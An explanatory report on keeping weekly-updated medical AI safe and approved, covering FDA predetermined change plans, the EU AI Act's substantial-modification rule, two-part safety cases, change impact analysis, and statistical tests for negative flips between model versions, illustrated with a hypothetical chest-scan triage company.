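*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, compared with fewer than 100 in 2018. However, there seems to be little published evidence on how many companies have released a new version under a plan or how well those versions worked.

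*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update was made under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly rules out). No patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. The developers also checked that, for subgroups of patients, the new version was not worse than the previous one by more than a set margin.

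This is good practice for one update. Over repeated updates, though, a subgroup's results could get slightly worse each time, because the developers would compare them only with the previous version's, while checking the overall results against the original targets. A single update is also weak evidence about a plan that a company would use 52 times a year.

### A plan for the scan company

Suppose the company sorts its 500 hospitals into ten groups of 50 according to their scanners and patients. A short plan might then run:

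- Description of modifications: every week, the company will retrain the model on new scans from the scanner types and adult age groups in the original approval. All hospitals will receive the same version, and the model will still only rank scans by urgency.
- Modification protocol: the company will test each version on 20,000 urgent scans that it has not used for training, 2,000 from each hospital group, and on a representative sample of all scans. It will release the version only if the miss rate is no more than 1% overall and 1.5% in any hospital group, and if the version marks no more than 10% of all scans as urgent. It will run the first approved version and the latest one on the same scans. For each listed condition, such as a collapsed lung, the new version's miss rate must be no more than one percentage point above that of either.
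- Impact assessment: recent scans should help the model keep up with changes in patients and equipment. A version could improve overall while getting worse for one hospital group, which the 1.5% limit addresses. Small losses could also build up over many weeks, which the comparison with the first approved version addresses.

The limit on scans marked urgent is necessary because a model could otherwise avoid missing any urgent scan by marking every scan urgent. The FDA similarly asks companies how they will check that a gain in one measure does not cause an unacceptable loss in another.

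The 1% limit is strict because it equals the current miss rate. A version that truly misses 1% of urgent scans would exceed the limit by chance in nearly half of all tests, so the company must also explain in the plan how it will allow for this.

The company has left new scanner types out of the plan, although FDA might accept them. This caution has some support, since the mammography model that Kelly and colleagues studied behaved quite differently on two scanners from the same manufacturer. The plan also excludes children because the company has evidence only from adults, and a child's chest looks different on a scan.

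The company could sort its next few changes like this:

| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Weekly retraining that meets every limit | Releases the version under the plan and records it |
| Weekly retraining with a 1.7% miss rate in one hospital group | Does not release the version |
| A new scanner type | Seeks fresh approval |
| Use on children | Seeks fresh approval |
| A new way of deciding which test scans were urgent | Seeks fresh approval, because the test method has changed |
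| A faster download that leaves every ranking the same | Records the change, without needing the plan |

### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act also exempts changes from reassessment if the provider planned them in advance. Once the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply, each system will need a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider or an independent organisation will carry this out, depending on the system. Article 43(4) will require a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

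Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

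The weekly scan update would therefore probably need no new assessment if the company had described it in enough detail at the start. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give. A company might write "weekly retraining to maintain performance" and argue that it had predetermined every later version. The FDA would be unlikely to accept that sentence as a plan, since it includes no limits or tests.

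Medical devices also come under a separate EU regulation with no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". It deals with changes mainly through companies' quality systems and the independent bodies that oversee them, so a change that passes under one law may still need attention under the other. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the FDA's plan the most developed reference point outside the EU. The scan company would benefit from making its European documentation as detailed, though European assessors don't have to accept it. Other regulators may move closer to the American method. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of device regulators finalised a document in 2026 on how its members could adopt such plans.

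### Small changes that add up

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that a model that keeps learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed. This could happen even if every update followed the plan. Suppose the plan required only that each version's miss rate be no more than 0.02 percentage points higher than the last version's. An increase of that size would add two missed urgent scans a day across all 500 hospitals, too few for most tests to detect. After 52 such increases, the miss rate would rise from 1% to 2.04%, and the hospitals would miss 204 urgent scans a day instead of 100.

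A fixed limit of 1% prevents this drift, but it protects only what the company measures. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 urgent scans each day show a collapsed lung, and the first version misses five of them. Over a year, that number could rise to 50 while the model improved on other conditions, keeping total misses at 100. Each weekly update would add, on average, less than one missed collapsed lung a day, so comparing it with the previous version would probably show nothing. Comparing the latest version with the first would show that the miss rate for collapsed lungs had risen from 1% to 10%.

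The comparison with the last version is still necessary. If a series of good updates brought the overall miss rate down to 0.6%, a new version that missed 0.95% would meet the limit and beat the first approved version, but it would miss 35 more urgent scans a day than the version it replaced.

US law also prevents gradual declines in one company's device from immediately lowering the standard for another's. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version that existed before those changes. Once FDA clears the changed version in a later submission, however, other makers may use that version for comparison.

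Comparison with the first version becomes less useful as that version ages. If the first version performs badly on today's patients, a new version can beat it and still be poor. The company can guard against this by keeping its fixed limits alongside the comparison. It could also agree to a full outside review once a year, in line with the periodic retesting that Kapusta and colleagues recommend.

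### Prompts and default settings

A company that writes its plan around retraining may overlook changes that don't alter the model's weights, like those that made Anthropic's programming assistant worse. FDA's examples of device parts that a company might modify include data processing, coefficients and the model's architecture, but not prompts or default settings. A company could easily treat a new prompt as routine configuration and skip the tests in its plan.

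The law is broader than those examples. In the United States, whether a change needs a submission depends on how it could affect safety and effectiveness, whichever part the company alters. The AI Act's definition likewise covers changes to the system, not only to its model. A prompt change that matters therefore needs approval even if the plan does not mention prompts, though the company might not recognise that it matters.

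The best reply is probably to define the component as everything that can alter its output. The scan company would give the weights, feature definitions, thresholds, prompts, settings and serving software a single version number, and run the same tests whenever any of them changed. If all the rankings stayed the same, it could record the change without seeking fresh approval.

This works less well for the short note that a language model writes beside each scan. Two notes can use different words and both be right, or differ by one word that makes an urgent finding sound routine. The scan company also cannot promise to control changes by the language model's supplier. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version, or treat each new version as a change that needs its own tests.

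Regulators have not decided how to handle such products. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. American and British officials have since discussed rules better suited to these devices, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

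### Changes nobody foresaw

A plan approved in advance for Cloudflare's bot-detection model would probably not have mentioned the change to database permissions that set off the company's outage. A plan doesn't need to cover changes that the company will notice, such as a new scanner type, because any significant change outside the plan goes back to the regulator. But this doesn't help when the company fails to connect a change with the model.

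The company could instead write the plan around results, promising that the miss rate will stay at or below 1% whatever it changes. This would cover more surprises, but only those that show up in the tests. The regulator would also have no particular changes to examine. Approving a plan broad enough to allow any change that passes the company's tests amounts to approving the company's process, and has the same weaknesses.

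A narrower remedy is to name events that suspend the plan. The scan company might agree to suspend it if two versions in a month failed their tests, if a hospital group replaced a quarter of its scanners, or if a fault from a source not mentioned in the plan reached patients. The regulator would then review the current version before the company resumed weekly releases. These triggers would stop the company from releasing more versions under a plan that had already failed once, though they would not prevent the first unforeseen fault.

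## Writing a safety case that stays valid as versions change

A plan approved in advance lets the scan company release a version every week without asking the regulator about each one. The company still needs a safety case for every version, but it cannot write 52 full ones a year. If a careful review took 30 working days, the reviews alone would need 1,560 working days a year, the full-time work of about seven people. A single case written for the first version would not be enough either, because its evidence would soon describe software that no hospital runs.

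The company can avoid both problems by dividing the case into two linked parts. In the longer part, it argues that the update pipeline will block most bad versions and limit the harm from any that get through. This part changes only when the pipeline does, so reviewers can spend their 30 days on it once a year. The
 shorter part is where the company argues that each week's version is acceptable. If each weekly review takes half a day, reviewing both parts takes 56 days a year.

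Dividing the case also makes it clearer. Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that many authors mix arguments about how a design controls each hazard with reasons to trust the evidence, such as staff competence. The result is often long and rambling, and readers lose sight of the risk. Hawkins separates these two kinds of argument, adds a third about how people use the system, and marks each point where one depends on another.

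### The two parts written out

The main claim of the scan company's pipeline argument might be that few bad versions will reach hospitals, and that the company will withdraw any that does before it causes 100 extra missed urgent scans. A version that doubled the miss rate at the five canary hospitals would cause only seven extra misses in a week. A version that missed half of all urgent scans would cause about 49 a day, but radiologists would probably notice within a day or two.

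| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline blocks most bad versions | No version can reach a hospital without passing every test, and the tests detect the faults the company knows about | The pipeline blocked all 60 versions that engineers had damaged on purpose | A kind of fault that nobody planted, or a way around the tests |
| A bad version that passes the tests harms few patients | Only five hospitals receive a version at first, and the company checks their results before sending it further | Download records for the last 52 versions | A later step that sends something to all 500 hospitals at once, or a fault too small to notice at five |
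| The company can withdraw a version within an hour at almost every hospital | Each hospital's computer keeps the last known good version and can switch to it without a download | In last month's drill, 497 hospitals switched within an hour | A version that stops the computer from starting, or a fault that the older version shares |

The last known good version is the most recent one that has worked in service. The company keeps it ready for a rollback. The second row is the weakest because it depends on how much the company can learn from five hospitals in the time allowed, and that depends on how it chooses its stages.

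The main claim of the version argument is that version 31 is acceptable for ranking adult chest scans by urgency at the 500 hospitals.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses no more than 1% of urgent scans overall and 1.5% in any hospital group | The test scans resemble the hospitals' current scans | 160 misses in 20,000 urgent scans (0.8%), and 24 in 2,000 (1.2%) in the worst group | New scanners or scanner software, different patients, or wrong diagnoses in the test set |
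| It marks no more than 10% of scans as urgent | The sample has the same mix of scans as the hospitals | 6.1% of the sample marked urgent | A change in the mix of scans |
| It is not much worse at finding any listed condition | The company ran this version, the last one and the first approved one on the same scans | The largest rise in a miss rate was 0.4 percentage points | A serious condition missing from the list |
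| Only the weights have changed | Identical files should behave identically | The other files match those of version 30 exactly | A change outside the package, such as one to a hospital's computer |
| The pipeline argument holds today | Someone has checked each of its assumptions | A signed and dated checklist | Any failed assumption in the pipeline argument |

A very bad version is unlikely to pass this test by chance. A version with a true miss rate of 2% on urgent scans would miss about 400 of the 20,000, and would almost never miss as few as the 200 that the limit allows. If such a version passed, the likely reason would be that the test scans no longer resembled the hospitals' scans, or that the test was broken. The reviewer should therefore spend most of the half day on the assumptions in the last column.

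Each part of the case reduces how much the other has to prove. Suppose one in 20 candidate versions is bad and the tests block nine out of ten of those. The company would then release a bad version about once every four years, and only five hospitals would receive it at first. The company can therefore accept some doubt in the version argument as long as the pipeline argument holds. If last month's rollback drill had failed, the company should delay version 31, even if its test results were excellent.

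### Tracing a change through the case

Change impact analysis identifies which parts of a safety case a change has weakened. Suppose a manufacturer sends new software to the scanners at 100 hospitals, two of the ten hospital groups. The software sharpens the edges in each image to help radiologists see fine detail. The scan company has changed nothing, and all 500 hospitals are running version 31.

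The company first identifies which evidence used the changed item. Of the 20,000 urgent test scans, 4,000 came from these two groups, and those 4,000 were all made with the old scanner software. The comparison of conditions and the sample for counting scans marked urgent also included images from these scanners. The download records and the rollback drill involved no images. The company can identify the affected evidence quickly only if it recorded which scanner software was used for each test scan.

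Next, it marks the claims that depend on the affected evidence. The framework in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels valid, invalid and uncertain. In this example, "invalid" means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
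| No more than 1.5% missed in each of the two groups | Invalid | No test used images from the new scanner software |
| No more than 1.5% missed in each of the other eight | Valid | Their scanners have not changed |
| No more than 1% missed overall | Uncertain | A fifth of the test scans no longer represent their hospitals |
| No more than 10% marked urgent | Uncertain | Sharper edges might make more scans look urgent |
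| No listed condition much worse | Uncertain | Some conditions may depend more on fine edges |
| Hospitals can switch versions within an hour | Valid | The drill used no images |
| Switching to the older version would end the harm | Invalid | The company has not tested the older version on the new images either |

The overall miss rate could hide a serious problem, because it could stay within its 1% limit while both affected groups exceeded theirs. In the test, the other eight groups accounted for 128 of the 160 misses. If the miss rate in the two affected groups rose to 1.8%, they would account for 72 misses, making the total 200 in 20,000, or 1%.

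In the last row of the table, a change to the scanner software undermines the pipeline argument as well. Rolling back the model works when the new version caused the fault, but here the images changed, and version 30 may rank them as badly as version 31. The hospitals would have to restore the old scanner software or stop using the ranking.

The company then decides what to rerun, starting with quick tests that could reveal serious harm. If the manufacturer can reprocess the raw data from the 4,000 stored scans, the company can run version 31 on the old and reprocessed images and compare the rankings. The diagnoses stay the same, so this might take only hours. The company should also test fresh scans, in case the new software behaves differently in daily use. The 100 hospitals produce 2,000 urgent scans a day, but confirming the diagnoses takes longer. Until the results arrive, the hospitals'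 radiologists can read scans in order of arrival. The company does not need to repeat the rollback drill or retest the other eight groups.

Finally, the company records who accepted the result. In safety-critical industries, as Feakins and colleagues explain, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Suppose the new tests show that miss rates in the two groups have risen from 0.8% to 1.3% and 1.4%, which is still within the limit. The record should name the person who accepted the increase and give their reasons, because readers who see only "passed" can't tell that anyone made a choice.

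This kind of analysis can put too many claims in doubt or too few. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found people do most of this maintenance by hand, with high costs and frequent errors, and that their analyses are often too pessimistic. If every small change puts every claim in doubt, the engineers will have to repeat everything or start to ignore the marks. An analysis can also miss a connection that nobody recorded. In this example, the company might not hear about the scanner software unless a hospital reported it.

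### Ways to keep the case up to date

Researchers have proposed several ways to automate some of this work, but the evidence for them comes mostly from small demonstrations.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for the most capable AI models. According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal links claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and uses a partly automated system to revise the case as the AI system changes. The scan company might link its 1% claim to a weekly count of urgent scans that radiologists found among the routine ones. If the count rose too high, software would mark the claim as doubtful, even if the company had not released a new version.

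This kind of indicator can improve while care gets worse. If radiologists came to trust the ranking and read the routine scans less carefully, they would find fewer missed cases, and the count would fall. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a safety-case template about cyber risks, which doesn't show that it can maintain a case through hundreds of real updates.

Lee and colleagues developed the idea into what they call the continuous-evolution pattern, an outline that a provider can fill in for each update. Its main claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." The provider supports the claim with these arguments and records:

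- The provider followed a formal procedure for controlling changes, including rollback.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests compared with the previous version or another system.
- Live indicators have stayed within limits that the provider declared in advance.
- An audit trail shows that people re-examined and approved the updated case.

Each piece of evidence, such as a test report, incident trend or release approval, needs a date and an automatic link to earlier versions. This pattern fits the two-part case well because change control belongs in the pipeline argument and the comparison between versions in the version argument.

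The wording of the comparison is a weakness because a small test may fail to detect a large decline. Suppose the company tried both versions on only 500 urgent scans, and the old version missed five while the new one missed ten. The observed miss rate would double, but the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the new version would pass. A provider could even make passing easier by testing less. The scan company should instead use the rule from another of Lee and colleagues' patterns, which requires the provider to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any decline is smaller than a margin set in advance.

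Lee and colleagues' only case study used a different pattern from the continuous-evolution one. It covered a government system in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders, and it did not follow the system through any updates. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and human pair was inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pair 3.0%, a difference of less than one tender. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a case fed by live data could overload the people maintaining it, and that the necessary automation and standards do not yet exist.

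Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework specifies in more detail what happens after a change. The provider labels each claim with the evidence it needs, the monitor that checks its assumptions and the cost of renewing it. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, an engineer reviews the claim. After an update, the provider uses the differences between versions, the monitor logs and any incident reports to mark each claim. It then plans new evidence for the doubtful claims, prioritizing them by cost and danger.

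The evidence in this framework comes largely from formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every state that a model of the system can reach. The researchers tried the framework on an imaginary robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. They checked, among other things, that its safety controller could never get stuck. They also wrote a program that reruns one of their two checking tools whenever an engineer edits the required properties, then rebuilds the argument from the results.

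The researchers built only the design stage, inserted the labels by hand, and left the monitors and the analysis of updates for future work. The robot's safety controller had 209 states in the main check, and they could write down exactly how it should behave. Nobody can do that for a scan model that learned from examples. The method seems more useful for the release pipeline than for the model. For instance, the scan company could try to prove that its release software can never send a version to all 500 hospitals before someone has checked the canary group.

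### Letting software decide whether to release

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes the most automated approach, a pipeline that stores each safety result as a machine-readable record. The record contains the property tested, a description, the measurement used, its value, the conditions and a link to the evidence. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so that nobody can attach an old result to a new file unnoticed. Rules combine these records into a safety case for the whole system, and an automated policy then approves or blocks the release.

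Zhao illustrates the method with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents at 95% accuracy, and an update adds 2,000 at 80%. The pipeline takes the weighted average, 92%, as the new accuracy without testing the combined collection. Other rules make one claim depend on another. For example, the pipeline accepts a score for how well the system finds documents only if the training logs show that training finished properly.

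After release, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%. The policy alerts an engineer if the rate reaches 3%, and the pipeline automatically restores the previous version if it exceeds 4%.

The 92% figure describes the average document, but users' questions may draw on some documents more than others. If half of their questions drew on the new documents, the material behind the answers would be 87.5% accurate. An automated policy can also act quickly on a higher error rate without establishing why it rose, so the rollback might not help. Zhao suggests that the rate rose when users began asking about subjects the documents covered poorly, and the previous version would get the same questions.

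Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept, so it offers no evidence about how often such a gate would block good versions or approve bad ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists combining evidence and certifying systems throughout their lives among the field's remaining research challenges.

The scan company can still use part of the idea now. Software can safely block any version that fails a limit, because the hospitals will keep the version they have. A long delay would also do harm, though. Automatic approval needs stricter conditions. The company might allow it only if every claim is valid, someone has recently checked every assumption and the change falls within the approved plan. A person would decide all other cases. Similarly, for judgements that software cannot make, Zhao suggests a policy that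 requires a digitally signed review from an expert.

The company should be wary of using a single confidence score for the whole argument at the gate. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest sending a claim back for review when its score drops below a threshold, such as 0.95. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating such scores would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. A list of doubtful claims is harder to automate than a score, but it shows the decision-maker what is wrong.

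### Arguments that confirm what their authors believe

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Hawkins summarises the objection, people writing a safety case presume the system is safe, look for evidence that supports this and tend to overlook evidence that does not. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a case free of this bias.

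The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod aircraft. *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's official report, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave lists prior assumptions of safety and audits that examined only the process among its faults. But the report also concluded, in a passage that Hawkins quotes, that a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft. The accident is strong evidence that a bad safety case can give false comfort, but not that a good one is useless.

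Critics also have to show that other methods avoid the bias. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why civil aviation assessors would be any less prone to it. Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies presenting the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems. These are practitioners' impressions, and they don't rule out bias in both systems.

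Hawkins requires safety case authors to look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument. A challenge can be evidence that a claim is false or a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. The authors can show that the challenge is mistaken, change the design or the argument, justify their confidence in the disputed evidence, add requirements for the system's users, or monitor for problems.

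In Hawkins's example, the safety case for an insulin pump first lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. A challenge based on experience with earlier pumps reveals that the materials can cause allergic reactions, which become a fourth hazard. Another challenge, that patients might not follow the instructions, leads to claims about training and audits. A record of every challenge, including rejected ones, lets a reviewer see what was considered. An independent reviewer then examines the case.

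Hawkins constructed this simple example, so it shows how the method works but not that real authors would find the challenges that matter. Writing a version argument every week also makes the bias worse, because a template with spaces for passing results encourages people to fill them in and move on. The scan company could add a required entry to the template for the worst result found that week. It could also give a different engineer each week a day to look for scans that the new version ranks badly, and judge that engineer by the failures they find.

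MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe. If the engineer's searches never change a version or a test, the company should suspect it has this culture.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weak. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, acknowledge this in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews, and the paper describes reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They argue that most safety activities have the same problem, because accidents are rare and nobody can build the same railway twice to compare methods. They think researchers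 should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

That reply is fair, but it leaves open how much a company should spend. This may be easier to answer for weekly AI updates than for nuclear plants, because a provider makes 52 release decisions a year instead of one every few years. The scan company could record how often the safety case led someone to stop or change a version that had passed every test. If this never happened in two years, the version argument would be adding little to the tests. Several providers would have to pool their records to learn much about serious harm.

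*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) mentions another criticism, that the value of safety cases depends on a strong regulatory culture. This applies especially to the version argument, which no regulator is likely to read every week. A sensible compromise would be for an outside reviewer to examine a few randomly chosen versions in full each year, without telling the company in advance which ones.

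Automating a safety case might also remove some of its benefit. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers think harder about their system, which might not happen if software wrote the case. The scan company could collect results and trace changes automatically, but still require a person to write the short explanation of why this week's version is acceptable.

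### Old evidence that looks current

To save time, Zhao's pipeline reruns only the checks that depend on a changed item and reuses stored results for the rest. This works if the pipeline's record of dependencies is complete. If the record doesn't link the scanner software to the accuracy test, the scan company's screen will still show the 0.8% miss rate after the scanners change. The case would carry today's date and a green mark, making the old evidence harder to notice than in a document from last year.

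Lee and colleagues' requirement to date all evidence helps, but a test run yesterday may use scans from 2023, which are three years old. Each record should therefore include the age of the scans and the scanner software that made them, as well as the test date. The company can also set expiry dates for evidence, perhaps one month for a rollback drill and three months for the diagnoses in the test set. Once evidence expires, the claim it supports becomes uncertain, even if nobody has reported a change.

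The company could rerun everything on recent scans every three months, instead of reusing stored results, to find missing connections that expiry dates do not reveal. If a new result differs from the stored one by more than chance would explain, something has changed that the tracing did not detect. The engineers can then look for the cause and add the connection to their records.

### A pipeline with few past failures

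A year of weekly releases without a bad one gives only limited support to the pipeline argument. If each of the 52 versions had the same independent chance p of being bad, the probability that all of them worked well would be (1 − p)⁵², which falls to 5% when p is about 5.6%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a bad release is below about 5.6%, which still allows nearly three a year. To show by the same method that the chance is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 good releases in a row, or 58 years of weekly updates.

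Even this calculation is too generous, because the releases are not all alike. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to using a single failure rate for machine learning components whose performance depends on the situation. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate the failure rate and its uncertainty separately for each. They tried this on a program that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, and report that it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate concealed.

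The scan company can do the same for each type of change. Suppose 45 of its 52 clean releases changed the weights, five changed the threshold and two changed the serving software. With 95% confidence, the share of bad releases could be as high as 6% for new weights, 45% for new thresholds and 78% for new serving software. Two clean releases are very little evidence that the next change to the serving software will be safe, and that change might stop every hospital's computer.

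The company can find out how well its pipeline catches faults sooner by planting faults than by waiting for them. If the pipeline blocks all 60 versions that engineers have damaged on purpose, the company can be 95% confident that the pipeline would miss fewer than 5% of similar faults. The result applies only to faults like those planted, so people who did not write the tests should choose which faults to plant. They could start with other companies' failures, such as Cloudflare's file that listed every feature twice or CrowdStrike's file that used an input for the first time.

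## Testing the new version against the old one

Comparing two versions of a model case by case reveals negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An average hides them because it shows only the net change. A new version that corrects 20 misses on a set of scans and adds none has the same miss rate as one that corrects 70 and adds 50.

Radiologists who have worked with a model for months may learn which scans it ranks badly and look harder at those. They have no such habit for the 50 scans that the old version ranked correctly and the new one ranks badly.

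Negative flips can appear even when the engineers make no mistake. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If each copy was right on half of the images where they differed, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the test images and correct errors on another 5.2%. The scan company retrains its model every week, so it should expect some flips each time.

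### Comparing fixes with breaks

Suppose the company runs both versions on the same 10,000 urgent scans. The old version misses 100. The new one catches 70 of those but misses 50 that the old one caught, so it misses 80 in total.

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught it | 9,850 | 50 |
| Old version missed it | 70 | 30 |

The usual way to check such a result is McNemar's test. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, it uses only the cases on which the two versions differ, here 120. If neither version were better, each of the 120 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

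(fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks) = 20² / 120 ≈ 3.3

The test statistic would have to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If neither version were better, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

The release manager therefore can't claim that the new version is better, but shouldn't conclude that the two are equally good either. A confidence interval is more useful here. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, calculate a 95% interval for the net gain as

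(fixes − breaks) ± 1.96 × √(n × [f + b − (f − b)²])

where n is the number of cases, and f and b are the shares fixed and broken. For the scan model this gives 20 ± 21.5. The new version might miss about 41 fewer urgent scans in 10,000 than the old one, or one or two more. A large overall decline is very unlikely, and for a routine weekly update that is probably what the manager most needs to know.

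The manager should then ask a radiologist to look at the 50 broken scans. If they are faint, doubtful cases from many hospitals, releasing the version would be reasonable. If 12 of them show collapsed lungs, the manager should hold it back, whatever the total.

A larger test would give a firmer answer. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% level:

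N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ² is the variance of the difference between the versions' results on a single case, about 0.012 for the scan model, and d is 0.002, so the company would need about 23,500 urgent scans. Many published comparisons are also too small by this standard. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 comparisons on a public ranking of language models had too few questions for the size of the gap shown.

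The formula assumes the cases are independent. On another ranking, accounting for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number of unresolved comparisons from four of nine to six. Scans from one hospital are also similar because they share scanners and patients, so 10,000 scans from 20 hospitals are weaker evidence than 10,000 from all 500.

### What real updates break

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in five updates to small, openly available language models. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 got about 63 more right than Qwen2.5, but it got 365 wrong that the older model had answered correctly. These were 29% of the older model's correct answers, or 12% of all the questions. Researchers use both rates, so readers need to check which one a study reports. On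 school mathematics problems, where both models did well, Qwen3 got wrong only 2.6% of the problems that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

Some of these flips may be noise, since a model's answer can change for trivial reasons when its confidence is low. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put each of 2,000 questions to each model ten times and counted only changes too large to be random variation. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but results reliably improved on 11% of questions and reliably worsened on 10%. The newer model did worse in physics and better in economics, law and psychology. In a second pair of models, performance in law fell, although the total number of declines for that pair was no larger than randomly swapping the version labels could produce.

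Cacioli also found that a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and that a quarter of the changes it reported were not reliable. The scan model gives the same score each time it reads the same scan, so one run is enough. The language model that writes the note beside each scan can word its answer differently each time, so the company should run it several times on every test case.

### Choosing how much worse is acceptable

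A company that releases a version every week can't prove an improvement every time. It only needs to show that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The version passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is on the acceptable side of the margin. In the example, the worst end of the interval is about 1.5 extra misses in 10,000 scans, so the version would pass with a margin of 10 extra misses, even though the test did not show an improvement.

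The margin should depend on how much harm the company and the hospitals would accept in return for the update. If all 500 hospitals have the version, an extra 10 misses in 10,000 means 10 more urgent scans read late every day. The hospitals might accept that for a week to get support for a scanner they have just bought, but not for a routine retraining that gives them nothing new.

Next, the company works out whether it can run a large enough test. The figures below use Kotawala's formula with the margin in place of d. They assume that the two versions are equally good and differ on 1.2% of urgent scans, and they give the new version an 80% chance of passing.

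| Margin (extra misses in 10,000 urgent scans) | Most extra late readings in a week at 500 hospitals | Urgent scans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 94,000 |
| 20 | 140 | 24,000 |
| 50 | 350 | 3,800 |

With its 20,000 test scans, the company can barely use a margin of 20. A new version as good as the old one would pass about 73% of the time, and the company would needlessly hold it back the rest of the time. If the hospitals can't accept a margin of 20, the company has to collect more scans. It will be tempted to widen the margin to 50 because the test would then need fewer scans, but a worse version could then pass and harm the hospitals' patients.

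The fixed 1% limit in the company's change plan applies alongside the margin, to stop small losses from adding up. For a few dangerous conditions, the company might allow no margin and have a doctor review every negative flip before release.

### Training a version to break less

The company can also reduce negative flips during training. In 2020 Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which adds a penalty when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's. The penalty is heavier on training examples that the old model got right, so the new model can still correct the old one's mistakes. With two training runs of the same classifier, this cut negative flips from 6.4% of test images to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of many models reduced flips further, to 1.7%, but the combined model was about 16 times as large. For language models, *MUSCLE*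 (2024) added a small trained component, called a compatibility adapter, to the updated model. Cacioli reports that this removed up to 40% of negative flips.

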